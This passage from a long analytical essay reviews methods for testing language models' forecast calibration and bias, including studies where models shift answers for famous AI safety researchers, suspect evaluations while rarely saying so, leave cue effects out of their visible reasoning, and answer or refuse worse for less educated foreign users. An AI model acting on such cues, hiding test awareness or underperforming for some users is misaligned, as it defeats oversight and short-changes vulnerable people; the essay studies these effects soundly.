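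Yang and colleagues varied the prompt for five models on 100 events, using a concise version, a verbose one and one rewritten by another model. Brier scores changed by about 0.01 or less, and they concluded that the models were robust to such changes. However, two prompts can produce very different forecasts with equal Brier scores. For example, if the true probability is 50%, forecasts of 40% and 60% have the same expected Brier score.

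They also scored the mean of the four prompts' forecasts, so their published averages still contain some information about individual forecasts. The squared error of the mean is lower than the average squared error by exactly the variance of the four forecasts, as with the midpoint of two forecasts in the first section.

Grok 4's four Brier scores average 0.180, and its mean forecast scored 0.177. The difference of 0.003 implies that its forecasts for the same question typically had a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points across the prompts. The same calculation gives about 4 points for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 for Llama 4 Scout. These figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded. The spreads are about as large as the distortion in the first section's example, but some of the variation must be random rather than an effect of the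 wording.

### Calibration without knowledge

A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything specific about tomorrow's weather. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about the events, not even their long-run frequency. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses the outcomes.

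The forecaster needs only a record of past forecasts and some randomness. In a simple version of the argument, suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast and on less than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between 40% and 50%. Rain would improve the record if the forecast is 50% and worsen it if the forecast is 40%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right weights, the overall record isn't expected to get much worse whether or not it rains. The opponent can't exploit the method without knowing how the coin will land.

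Language models don't work like this, but the theorem shows how little overall calibration proves. One remedy is to demand calibration within groups as well. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined multicalibration in 2018, in a paper on fairness in prediction. Take a collection of groups, which may overlap, and let g be 1 for forecasts in a group and 0 for the rest. A forecaster is multicalibrated if, for every group and every forecast value v,

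E[y − f | f = v, g = 1] = 0

up to a small tolerance. Among users with corporate email addresses, for example, events forecast at 70% must happen 70% of the time, and the same must hold for users without them.

Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that requires only the average error in each group to be zero:

E[(y − f)g] = 0

If one of the groups contains everybody, zero average error inside every group implies zero average error outside each group. The slope from regressing the error on the group indicator g is the difference between those two averages, so it is also zero. Multiaccuracy is therefore equivalent to unbiasedness plus a zero slope in one error regression per group. Multicalibration applies the same condition at each level of the forecast.

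That repetition catches cues that make a model's forecasts more extreme. Suppose a model gives correct forecasts of 30% and 70% without an email address, but shifts them to 25% and 75% with one. If both kinds of event are equally common, the errors with the address average zero, so the model is multiaccurate. But events it rates at 75% happen only 70% of the time, so it isn't multicalibrated.

Multicalibration can still miss a cue that makes a model withhold information. Suppose the same model forecasts 30% for half of the events and 70% for the other half without the address, but 50% for all of them with it. Half of the events happen, so the model is calibrated with the address as well as without it. The average difference between paired forecasts is also zero, because the address raises half of them by 20 points and lowers the other half by 20. To detect the cue, an analyst would have to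 look at the size of the individual differences, or regress the errors made with the address on the forecasts made without it. The slope of that regression is 1, which means the model had the information missing from its forecasts with the address.

### Asking for success and failure separately

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, look for bias without outcomes by asking for the probabilities of success and of failure in separate prompts. For example, one version of a scenario asks how likely someone is to pass an exam and the other how likely they are not to pass. Cho and Koshiyama used 60 such pairs with 16 models and calculated

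skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

in percentage points. They call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. The average was positive for 14 models, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. It was −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A nonzero skew does prove an error. The outcome cancels when one adds the two errors, much as it does in a paired design:

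(y − P(success)) + (1 − y − P(failure)) = 1 − P(success) − P(failure)

However, the skew does not measure optimism. Let p be the true probability of success. Let o be the optimism that a model adds to success and subtracts from failure, and let a be the amount by which it overrates whatever it is asked about. Any pair of answers fits this description:

P(success) = p + o + a

P(failure) = 1 − p − o + a

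The sum is 1 + 2a, so the skew is 2a and does not depend on optimism. For example, someone who gives 80% for success and 20% for failure when the true probability of success is 50% is very optimistic but has a skew of zero. In Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a startup is rated at 70% for success and 15% for failure. The skew is −15 percentage points, which would count as pessimistic under their definition.

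The individual averages fit this reading. GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average probability of 57.3% and failure 55.8%, so it overrated whichever outcome the prompt named by about 6.6 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 43.4% and 48.9%. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and is nearly right about risks, but that conclusion assumes that the average scenario has a true probability of 50%, and nobody knows the true probabilities of invented scenarios.

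Yang and colleagues also asked models separately for the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on their 100 events, whose outcomes were available. Averaging the "yes" forecast with 100% minus the "no" forecast improved calibration for four of five models. They take this as evidence that models are overconfident in "yes".

Post-training changes this tendency a great deal. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with the chat models made from them and found that the chat models' skew was 15 to 41 points higher in all four Llama pairs and 6 to 16 points lower in all five Qwen pairs.

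To check for sycophancy, they also changed the scenario's subject from "a person" to "you" or "your friend" and found an effect of less than two points. Skew is a poor measure of sycophancy because a model that flattered users by raising its probability of success and lowering its probability of failure equally would have the same skew as before. The flattery would show up in half the difference between the two answers, which equals p + o − ½. If an analyst asks both questions with and without a cue, p cancels and the change in this quantity is the cue's effect on optimism. The change in skew shows whether the cue also makes the model overrate what it is asked about.

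### Forecasts and the market price

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and entrants to its main tournament see each question's market price as of ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, tested 527 entries against the market. After correction for multiple testing, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate.

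This comparison puts entries at a disadvantage because the benchmark scores them against the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also did no better than copying the older price. A forecaster who used that price properly should expect to do at least as well as copying it, so doing worse than that over many questions is evidence of inefficiency.

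ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, Dominus reports median scores of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. This paired design clearly shows the effect of one added fact. The effect is not hidden conditioning, because the price is relevant to the answer, but replacing the price with a user's name would test for it.

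To find out whether a forecast contains anything that the price doesn't, an analyst can regress outcomes on both. With q for the price, a simple version is

y − q = a + c(f − q) + v

Suppose the price is 60%, the model's forecast is 70% and a is 0. If c is 0.2, the best combination of the two is 62%. A c of 0 means the model's forecast adds nothing to the price, and a c of 1 means it already includes everything in the price. A rational forecaster who has seen the price should have a c of 1, because the forecast error, y − f, is unrelated to both f and q.

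*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a group that builds forecasting systems, uses the logistic form:

logit Pr(y = 1) = β₀ + β₁ logit(q) + β₂ logit(f)

The coefficient β₂ is hard to estimate when forecasts stay close to the price, because little independent variation remains. When the paper ranked models by β₂ on random halves of the questions, the two rankings correlated at only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

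The paper therefore measures how much adding the forecast improves the fit, in log-likelihood per forecast. Adding a useless variable to a regression on N questions also improves the fit, by about 1/(2N) on average, which is 0.002 with 250 questions and 0.01 with 50. The paper subtracts this amount. The remaining gain averaged 0.0012 over 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026, equivalent to raising the probability given to an event that then happens from 60% to 60.07%. Newer models did no better than older ones.

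For 23 superforecasters the gain was 0.091, equivalent to going from 60% to about 66%. This figure is much less certain because it comes from a single round in which each person answered about 28 market questions, and the correction is reliable only in large samples. The result for models is an average over ForecastBench's standard runs, and gains were modestly higher for outside systems that do their own research.

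Market prices could also help with cue tests. In logs of real conversations, where users with corporate addresses ask about different events from other users, an analyst could regress f − q, the gap between the forecast and the market price for the same event, on the address. This can be done before outcomes are known. The method assumes that the market's errors are unrelated to who asks. The model must also forecast without access to the price, since copying the price would hide any effect of the address.

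### Errors that models share

Consulting several models gives little protection against error if they make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise".

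Most of that correlation could come from the outcomes. Every model's error includes the same outcome, y, so an outcome far from all the forecasts moves all the errors in the same direction. Suppose events happen half the time, and two models' forecasts are random numbers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, unrelated to each other or to the events. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of each model's forecasts is 0.0625, so the errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80. Two forecasters who both gave the true probability of every event would make identical errors, so their correlation would be 1.

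Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those figures are not a suitable comparison, because on events that happen half the time, even people guessing at random could not get below 0.5. Li and colleagues' report that squared errors correlated more strongly across models on later questions (0.62) than on earlier ones (0.42) has a similar problem.

Spiro also had the Metaculus community's forecasts, whose Brier score of 0.084 was far better than any model's. It would be better to subtract these from each model's forecast, rather than the outcomes, because they are less noisy. Correlating the resulting differences would remove most of the luck, although the community's errors would still affect both sets of differences. Yang and colleagues found that models' forecasts differed greatly even when all the models had received the same news and prices.

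Spiro's average errors are better evidence of a shared fault, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 points. If models also share a response to some cue, averaging their forecasts won't remove that response's effect.

### Whether models act on their stated probabilities

All these tests use the model's explicit probability forecasts. Its recommendations and actions may imply different probabilities, but these studies provide little evidence on whether they do.

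In one experiment, Yang and colleagues asked models for a plain yes or no ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the forecast. GPT-5's Brier score rose from 0.165 to 0.239, and the other four models also did much worse. This doesn't show that the stated probabilities were insincere, because a model that believed an event had a 70% chance and always named the more likely outcome would say "yes" all ten times. Prophet Arena's betting returns don't show whether the probabilities were sincere either, because the researchers used their own rule to turn them into bets.

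The chemistry experiments by Akke and colleagues offer some indirect support, since the beliefs implied by the models' choices showed the same overreaction as the beliefs a judge inferred from their reasoning. But the inferred beliefs were the judge's estimates, not probabilities the models had stated.

A more direct test would offer the model a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, at a price drawn at random. If the model acts on its stated probability of 70% and aims to maximise its expected winnings, it should buy below 70 cents and refuse above 70 cents. The price at which it switches from buying to refusing, as a fraction of $1, is the probability it acts on. The prompt would have to explain that the price is random, because models move their forecasts towards a price they are shown.

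The analyst could then repeat the offers with and without a cue. A model might state 70% to everyone but pay at most 60 cents, rather than 70, when the user has a corporate email address. A paired test would then find a ten-point cue effect in its purchases but none in its stated probabilities.

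## Answers that change for recognised people

The calibration studies never varied who was asking. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an experiment in which Zhong and colleagues repeatedly gave Claude the same questions and changed only the user, who might be a fast-food worker, a footballer or the person who leads Claude's character training.

### How identity reached the model

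Zhong and colleagues reproduced a normal Claude Code prompt, which includes the user's email address, and inserted an address of their choice. They also named the working folder after the user and added a memory file containing the user's name and employer or job. Claude Code uses such files to store facts between sessions. In a separate run, they supplied only the address.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recognised the famous users. When Zhong and colleagues asked it about the user, it named specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of them. It hedged more when it was given only an address.

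A model can sometimes recognise a user even when the address is left out. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, with no list of candidates and no web access. Models rarely identify writers they report not recognising. Comparing real conversations with and without an address may therefore underestimate the cue effect, because the model will have recognised some of the people whose address was left out.

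Each of the study's four groups had 70 identities:

| Group | Example | Background given |
|---|---|---|
| Famous AI people | Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI, a research institute |
| Affiliation twins | Kyle Joffrion | MIRI |
| General population | Kyle Joffrion | student |
| Famous people outside AI | Christian Klien | racing driver |

The twins separate the effect of a recognised name from that of an employer. Yudkowsky and the invented Joffrion at MIRI share an employer, so a difference between them comes from the name. The two Joffrions share a name, so a difference between them comes from the background and the email domain. For any outcome,

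famous − ordinary = (famous − twin) + (twin − ordinary)

Each comparison has a confound. The twins have names typical of the United States, while ten of the famous AI people work at organisations based in China, so the names differ in more than fame. The memory files give AI people an employer and ordinary people a job, so the comparison between the two Joffrions mixes the effect of working at MIRI with the effect of not being a student.

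Zhong and colleagues chose the famous AI people by hand and deliberately favoured safety and alignment researchers, who make up 23 of the 70. A different list could well give different group averages.

### Four tasks

In the first task, Claude predicts its own behaviour. In one scenario, it manages food-bank vouchers reserved for enrolled recipients, and a starving person who is not enrolled asks for one. Claude says whether it would issue the voucher, yes or no, then states how confident it is that it would act that way. Because Claude sometimes gave the probability of the opposite action, Zhong and colleagues replaced every answer x below 50% with 100% − x. This corrects misreadings but can also hide a real change, because a fall from 60% to 40% is recorded as 60% both times.

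The ability task shows Claude a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic benchmark, and asks it to estimate the probability that it would solve the question, without attempting it. In the grading task, Claude scores a chatbot's reply from 1 to 10, and the reply appears either as a quotation or as Claude's own previous turn. The last task consists of borderline requests, such as asking how to create a convincing hoax "for educational purposes". GPT-5.5, which did not see who the user was, judged whether Claude refused, gave substantive help or treated the user with suspicion.

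The asker's identity has no obvious bearing on the right answer to the first three tasks, but it may matter for a borderline request. A well-known security researcher may deserve more trust than a stranger, although the model cannot check that the address is genuine. A model that is more suspicious of some askers than others is responding to a cue, but whether that is an error depends on the policy one thinks it should follow.

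### Small averages and a few large shifts

Zhong and colleagues ran grading on Sonnet 4.6 and everything else on Sonnet 5, with about 100 items per task. They report each result as a shift from the general-population average. The table's standard deviations separate chance variation in one identity's average from differences between identities that would remain however many questions the model answered.

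| Outcome | Average shift, famous AI people | Chance variation (SD) | Lasting differences, ordinary people (SD) | Lasting differences, famous AI people (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own behaviour | −1.4 points | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.54 |
| Estimated ability | −1.5 points | 1.20 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| Grade out of 10, quoted reply | −0.11 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.083 |
| Use of reasoning, behaviour task | +4.0 points | 3.45 | 3.94 | 6.98 |

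(The last column is for addresses constructed from the person's employer. For 59 of the 70, Zhong and colleagues also used a published address.)

The affiliation twins shifted in the same direction as the famous AI people, but by less. The run with only an address showed the same pattern. Fame alone had little effect. With reasoning switched off, the average confidence shift for actors, athletes and other celebrities was +0.24 points.

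These averages are small, and most users would never notice them, but the lasting differences among famous AI people show that Claude treated some of them very differently from others. For Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points and reasoning became 25 points more frequent. Suspicion was 7.3 points lower for her and 14 points higher for the linguist Emily Bender. When Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by the size of their shifts across five outcomes, safety researchers took the top five places. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results describe how a model reacts to a name and are not evidence about the people themselves, none of whom appears to have sought special treatment.

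The individual figures for suspicion are less reliable than those for confidence, because chance variation accounts for about 36% of the variance in suspicion among famous AI people, against 8% for confidence. Whoever tops such a noisy ranking probably got there partly by luck. Suspicion of Askell was 11 points lower under her published address but only 3.3 points lower under the constructed one, and that gap is only about two standard deviations of chance variation.

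### Ordinary users as the yardstick

To decide whether a person's shift is unusual, one could ask whether it is larger than chance variation alone would produce. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter standard and asked whether it is larger than the differences among ordinary people. Everyone gets the same questions, so hard questions lower everybody's average equally. Let x be a famous person's average, and let x̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the 70 ordinary people's averages. A predictive test then uses

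t = (x − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/70))

The 1/70 term accounts for the uncertainty in x̄. For behavioural confidence, chance variation and lasting differences combine to give s = √(0.45² + 0.44²) = 0.63 points, so Askell's shift of −5.0 is nearly eight standard deviations from the ordinary average.

Zhong and colleagues also applied the test to ordinary people, comparing each one with the other 69. If an unusual person were included in their own comparison group, they would widen its distribution and look less unusual than they are. With hundreds of identities, some will stand out by chance, so the study also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the false discovery rate.

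For estimated ability, s is about 1.25 points, so a shift of −1.5, the group's average, would be unremarkable in any one person. The shift is clear when averaged over 70 people because the standard error of the gap between the two groups is about 0.25 points.

The lasting differences among ordinary people are not zero, so Claude's answers seem to depend slightly on which unknown person is asking. Because those differences are the baseline for the test, that dependence is treated as normal. The test also misses any effect that all users share, such as any added caution caused by the presence of a memory file.

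A lower average could mean that Claude marks everything down a little or that it reassesses particular items. To check, Zhong and colleagues ranked each user's items from lowest to highest and compared the ranks between groups. After correction, the rank differed significantly for 28 of 100 items when Claude graded quoted replies, but for only 4 of 99 ability questions. Claude therefore seems mostly to mark everything down, which does less harm to someone who uses the grades to choose the better of two replies than to someone who rejects every reply below a fixed mark.

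### As an error regression

Zhong and colleagues did not run an error regression, but their design allows one. For question i and identity j it is

e_ij = a_i + γ_A A_j + γ_R R_j + γ_N N_j + u_j + v_ij

A is 1 for anyone with an AI affiliation, R is 1 only for famous AI people, and N is 1 for celebrities outside AI. The slope γ_A measures the effect of the affiliation, and γ_R the further effect of a recognised name. Each question has its own intercept, a_i, which absorbs the outcome, so regressing −f instead of the error gives the same slopes without any outcome data. For estimated ability, γ_A + γ_R is about +1.5 points, which is positive because a lower forecast means a higher error.

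The remaining terms are u_j, the lasting effect of a person, and v_ij, the variation in a single answer. Ignoring u_j would mean treating the 7,000 confidence answers for famous AI people as independent, which would give their average a standard error of about 0.06 points. The correct figure is about 0.19, because there are only 70 people.

All this assumes that the outcome is the same for every user. For a central bank's decision that is obvious, but for "Will I solve this problem?" it isn't. Claude reasoned more often for famous AI people on the behaviour task and on borderline requests. If it also worked harder on their exam questions, it might really be more likely to solve them. With y₁ and y₀ for the outcomes under the two identities, the difference in errors is

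e₁ − e₀ = (y₁ − y₀) − (f₁ − f₀)

and the first bracket may not be zero. If the extra effort helps, Claude's estimates for famous AI people should be higher than for others, and they were lower.

### Letting the model attempt the questions

Zhong and colleagues told Claude not to solve the exam questions, so they have no outcomes to show whose estimates are better.

Getting the outcomes would be fairly easy. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Those models are now old, but newer ones are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model tested, overestimated its success on two benchmarks of command-line tasks by 13 and 15 points.

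That changes how the shift looks. Suppose Claude overestimates its chance of success by b on average, and that a famous name lowers every estimate by d. The mean squared distance from the true probabilities then changes by

d² − 2db

This is negative whenever b is greater than d/2. With d at 1.5 points, Claude gives famous AI people better estimates if its overconfidence exceeds 0.75 points, which seems very likely given these results. If the overconfidence were 10 points, the Brier score for famous AI people would be about 0.003 lower. Claude probably gives everyone estimates that are too high, but those it gives famous AI people are slightly less so.

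Having the model attempt the questions would also show whether its actual success rate depends on the user, which is the y₁ − y₀ term in the formula. A central bank makes each decision only once, but a model can attempt a question many times under each user identity, so the analyst can estimate the true probabilities and remove most of the luck from the errors. Measuring small differences would still take a lot of compute, because solving a hard question takes far more than predicting success, and even 7,000 independent attempts per group could leave a standard error of more than 0.8 percentage points.

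The analyst would also have to control how much the model reasons. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off because a reasoning model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate that is meant to come first. If a famous name makes Claude think longer about an exam question, its estimate may rest on a partial attempt. The forecasts with and without the name would then use different information, and the lower one might be better informed. The name would still be influencing the answer, but through how much work the model did.

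The equivalent for predictions of behaviour would be to put Claude in a simulated version of the food-bank scenario and see what it does. For grades, the dataset records which of two replies annotators preferred, so an analyst can at least check whether Claude distinguishes the preferred reply from the other better for some users than for others.

### Other models, other people

Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek, replacing Claude Code with a plain system prompt. They used only five identities: Askell, and two invented women, each presented with either an Anthropic or a Gmail address.

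| Task | Models with a lower result for Askell than for the Gmail users | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own behaviour | 22 of 24 | 16 |
| Grading a quoted reply | 21 of 24 | 13 |
| Grading a reply as its own | 22 of 24 | 12 |

No model shifted significantly the other way. Zhong and colleagues picked Askell because she had a large effect on Claude, so the effect is probably somewhat exaggerated for the models used to pick her. The comparison is a fresh test for the other developers' models, and the results are impressively consistent.

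This test is weaker than the main one because two Gmail users are too few to show how much ordinary people differ. In Sonnet 5, the gap between one ordinary person and the average of two others would have a standard deviation of about 0.54 points from lasting differences alone, however many questions they shared. The 24 comparisons also use the same two names, so if models happen to be slightly more confident with those two, many of the results will be shifted in the same direction.

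GLM-5.2 was tested on all 280 identities, except in the ability task, which cost too much. Its confidence fell by 1.39 points for famous AI people under constructed addresses and by 1.64 under published ones, much as Claude's had. Grades fell by 0.05 to 0.08. Safety researchers again filled eight of the top ten places by size of shift, but they were not the same people. Yudkowsky had by far the largest shifts, while Askell came 45th. An audit that used only Askell would have missed most of this behaviour, so testing one famous person is a poor way to rule it out in a model.

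An invented person, Angel Diaz, with an address at the safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked second on GLM-5.2 but 37th on Claude. Diaz's shifts on GLM-5.2 averaged 2.40 standard deviations over four outcomes. If those outcomes were independent and normally distributed, at least one of the 280 identities would average that high by chance in fewer than one run in twenty. But two of the four are versions of the same grading task, which makes a chance result more likely than that. Another possible explanation is that an employer's name sometimes shifts answers nearly as much as a famous person's name.

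### What the reasoning leaves out

Reading the model's reasoning will mostly fail to catch this behaviour. Zhong and colleagues had another model search 14,066 trials from the main runs, chosen from the identities with the most extreme shifts. It flagged a mention of the user's identity in 0.84% of them and a suspicion of being tested in 1.5%.

For the typical combination of person and task, the searching model flagged a mention in one trial in a hundred. Mentions that rare can't explain the shifts in confidence. After the adjustment for misreadings, confidence always lies between 50% and 100%, so one answer in a hundred can move a person's average by at most half a percentage point. However, the searching model may have missed some mentions, and hand-checking could not rule out that it missed more than half of those about testing. Sonnet also supplies only summaries of its reasoning, which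 may leave out some mentions.

Switching the reasoning off gives better evidence. Under constructed addresses, the average confidence shift for famous AI people was −1.07 points without reasoning and −1.34 with it, and Askell's was −5.02 without reasoning and −5.49 with it. Most of the effect doesn't need written reasoning, so the reasoning may contain nothing relevant for a monitor to find.

Stated jobs affect Claude's answers differently, as Zhong and colleagues found by changing only the line about work for 32 invented employees of leading AI companies. Saying that someone tests Claude for misaligned behaviour lowered its confidence by 3.82 points with reasoning and 1.70 without. For some of these people, Claude's reasoning mentioned the evaluation in 48% of responses, so a monitor could catch much of this effect.

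How often a model mentions a cue across all trials is a crude measure of disclosure, because most answers would have been the same for any user. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) check only the pairs in which a cue changed the decision. They found that a sentence about a loan applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and that the model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. Unless the analyst repeats each prompt, this measure still includes some decisions that flipped by chance.

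Models seem to be explicitly mentioning the user's identity less often. In the comparison of 24 models, GLM-4.6 mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning about Askell, Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, and the latest GPT and Claude models in less than 3%. Changes in how companies summarise reasoning could explain part of this decline, but mentions also became less common in GLM and DeepSeek, which are open-weight models. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception at 63%.

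### Tasks chosen because they worked

Before the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues tried several tasks on a few identities and kept the tasks that showed an effect. They also picked the Claude versions with some of the largest effects. The main runs used new answers, so this selection does not invalidate their significance tests, but it does mean that −1.4 points probably overstates how much a famous name changes Claude's answers in general.

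One task they dropped was judging whether a transcript showed reward hacking, meaning that a model had gamed its objective. The dropped tasks were mostly objective questions that Sonnet already answered almost perfectly. This fits the idea that identity matters most where the model has no firm answer, but such a small pilot could also have missed modest effects, or effects specific to people it didn't include.

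The gap between users also depends on the grading prompt. The original prompt attributes the reply to Claude. Attributing it to GPT or asking for objectivity narrowed the gap but did not close it, while some detailed marking schemes closed it completely. Part of the effect may therefore be Claude's modesty about its own work in front of an expert. In the version that presents the reply as Claude's own earlier turn, the model might also notice that it didn't write the reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, study this ability and warn that it could undermine tests that insert turns in this way.

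### When the model suspects a test

A famous safety researcher who asks Claude about its own behaviour is quite likely to be testing it. The name might therefore lower Claude's confidence because Claude suspects a test, not because of anything it knows about the person.

In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) show that much weaker hints have this effect. They added a paragraph to the prompt, written like either an AI researcher or an ordinary user, and asked models whether they were in an evaluation. The researcher's style raised the share of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points. Even when told that they were talking to real users, the models answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Baek and colleagues suspect that models try to give researchers what they expect. That would also fit Zhong and colleagues' results,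 because a safety researcher might well approve of a model that doubts itself and marks its own work harshly.

A model may suspect it is being tested even if it rarely says so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic examined the internals of a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says almost nothing about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

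The shift in estimated ability is an error whether or not it arises because the model suspects a test. An exam question is equally hard in a test and in ordinary use, so the model's chance of success should be the same in both unless it intends to try less hard in one.

The more serious problem for an audit is that suspicion could change the baseline. If Claude doubts that an invented student with a tidy Gmail address is real, the "ordinary" answers in the experiment may differ from those real students get. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was targeting were simulated. Equal doubt about all 280 identities would cancel out of every shift, but stronger doubt about some names than others would not, and the shifts alone can't show which happened. A direct check would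 be to have some of the named researchers and some ordinary users ask the same questions from their own accounts. If the gap between the two groups' answers matches the gap between their invented versions, suspicion of invented users is not distorting the result much.

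## Demographic cues and assigned roles

Few users are famous, but many reveal their age, education or country of origin when they write to a chatbot. If the questions have an answer key, an analyst can check whether such details make a model's answers wrong. An analyst could not determine this from the shifts in confidence and grades for famous people.

### Biographies and wrong answers

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and scored the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. In one experiment, paired biographies had the same hobbies and interests but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions each model answered correctly.

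| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude was 2.4 points less accurate for the less educated American than for the more educated one. The gap between the two Iranians was 25.5 points. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in this experiment, but it fell by two to three points for six less educated users in another.

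Llama's results show why a prompt with no biography is a poor baseline. All four biographies lowered its accuracy by more than 11 points, and it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one. But with biographies adapted from real PhD students' web pages, it scored 89% to 91%. Comparing two biographies is safer because both prompts then contain one.

The effect also depends on the particular biography. Claude got about 80% right for two other less educated Iranians, over ten points more than for the one in the table. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points on 1,000 questions, so other details of the biographies must matter. Measuring the effect of education therefore requires many biographies, even with 1,000 questions for each.

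Some of the Claude responses that Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted as not correct were refusals. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For example, it would not tell one of these users on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, but it answered correctly for everyone else, so it evidently could have answered.

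These models are now very old. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested three newer models, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, with 18 identities, each stated in a few words such as "I am Asian". Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, differed by up to 3.8 points between identities, though the average deviation was under 1 point. On a harder benchmark, gpt-oss-20B deviated by 4.5 points on average. These gaps are mostly smaller than Claude 3 Opus's, but a few words are a much weaker cue than a biography in broken English, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress. None of the three is a frontier model either.

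Zhang and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true answers from false ones. The probes' accuracy varied much less between identities than the accuracy of Llama's answers did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the identity changes the model's answers but not its knowledge. Claude's refusals fit this conclusion, though the probes' stability comes partly from averaging ten of them.

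### Accuracy and confidence together

Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not record how confident the models were. If they had, their design would allow an error regression in which the forecast is the model's confidence in its own answer. For question i and biography j, let y be 1 if the answer is correct and p the stated confidence:

y_ij − p_ij = a_i + γc_j + u_ij

Here c marks the less educated user, and the intercept a_i accounts for the difficulty of each question. If every question is paired with both users, the slope γ is the change in accuracy minus the change in confidence. The cue can affect the outcome, so the outcome does not cancel, as with Claude's chances of solving exam questions.

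Suppose the model is 80% accurate and 80% confident for the more educated user. For the less educated one, several things could happen:

| Effect of the cue | Accuracy | Confidence | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers, matching confidence | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Same answers, lower confidence | 80% | 70% | +0.10 |
| Worse answers, higher confidence | 70% | 85% | −0.15 |

A model passes this test if the cue makes its answers worse and its confidence falls to match. Its confidence is still an efficient forecast, and the user gets fair warning, but the answers are still worse. The analyst should therefore also regress correctness and confidence on the cue separately. If only confidence falls, the user may ignore good advice. Worse answers with higher confidence are the most dangerous combination, because they encourage the user to rely on the model when it is less reliable.

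Asking for the probability that a *given* option is correct avoids the problem. The answer key is then the same for both users, so the outcome cancels again, and a fall from 80% to 70% in the probability assigned to the right option counts as a ten-point error.

A model reports no confidence when it refuses a question, so it is better to regress refusal on the cue as a separate outcome. Suppose a model refuses 11% of a user's questions and gets 95% of the others right. It has answered 84.6% of all the questions correctly, but an analyst who dropped the refusals would measure 95% accuracy and see no loss.

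### Real conversations as cues

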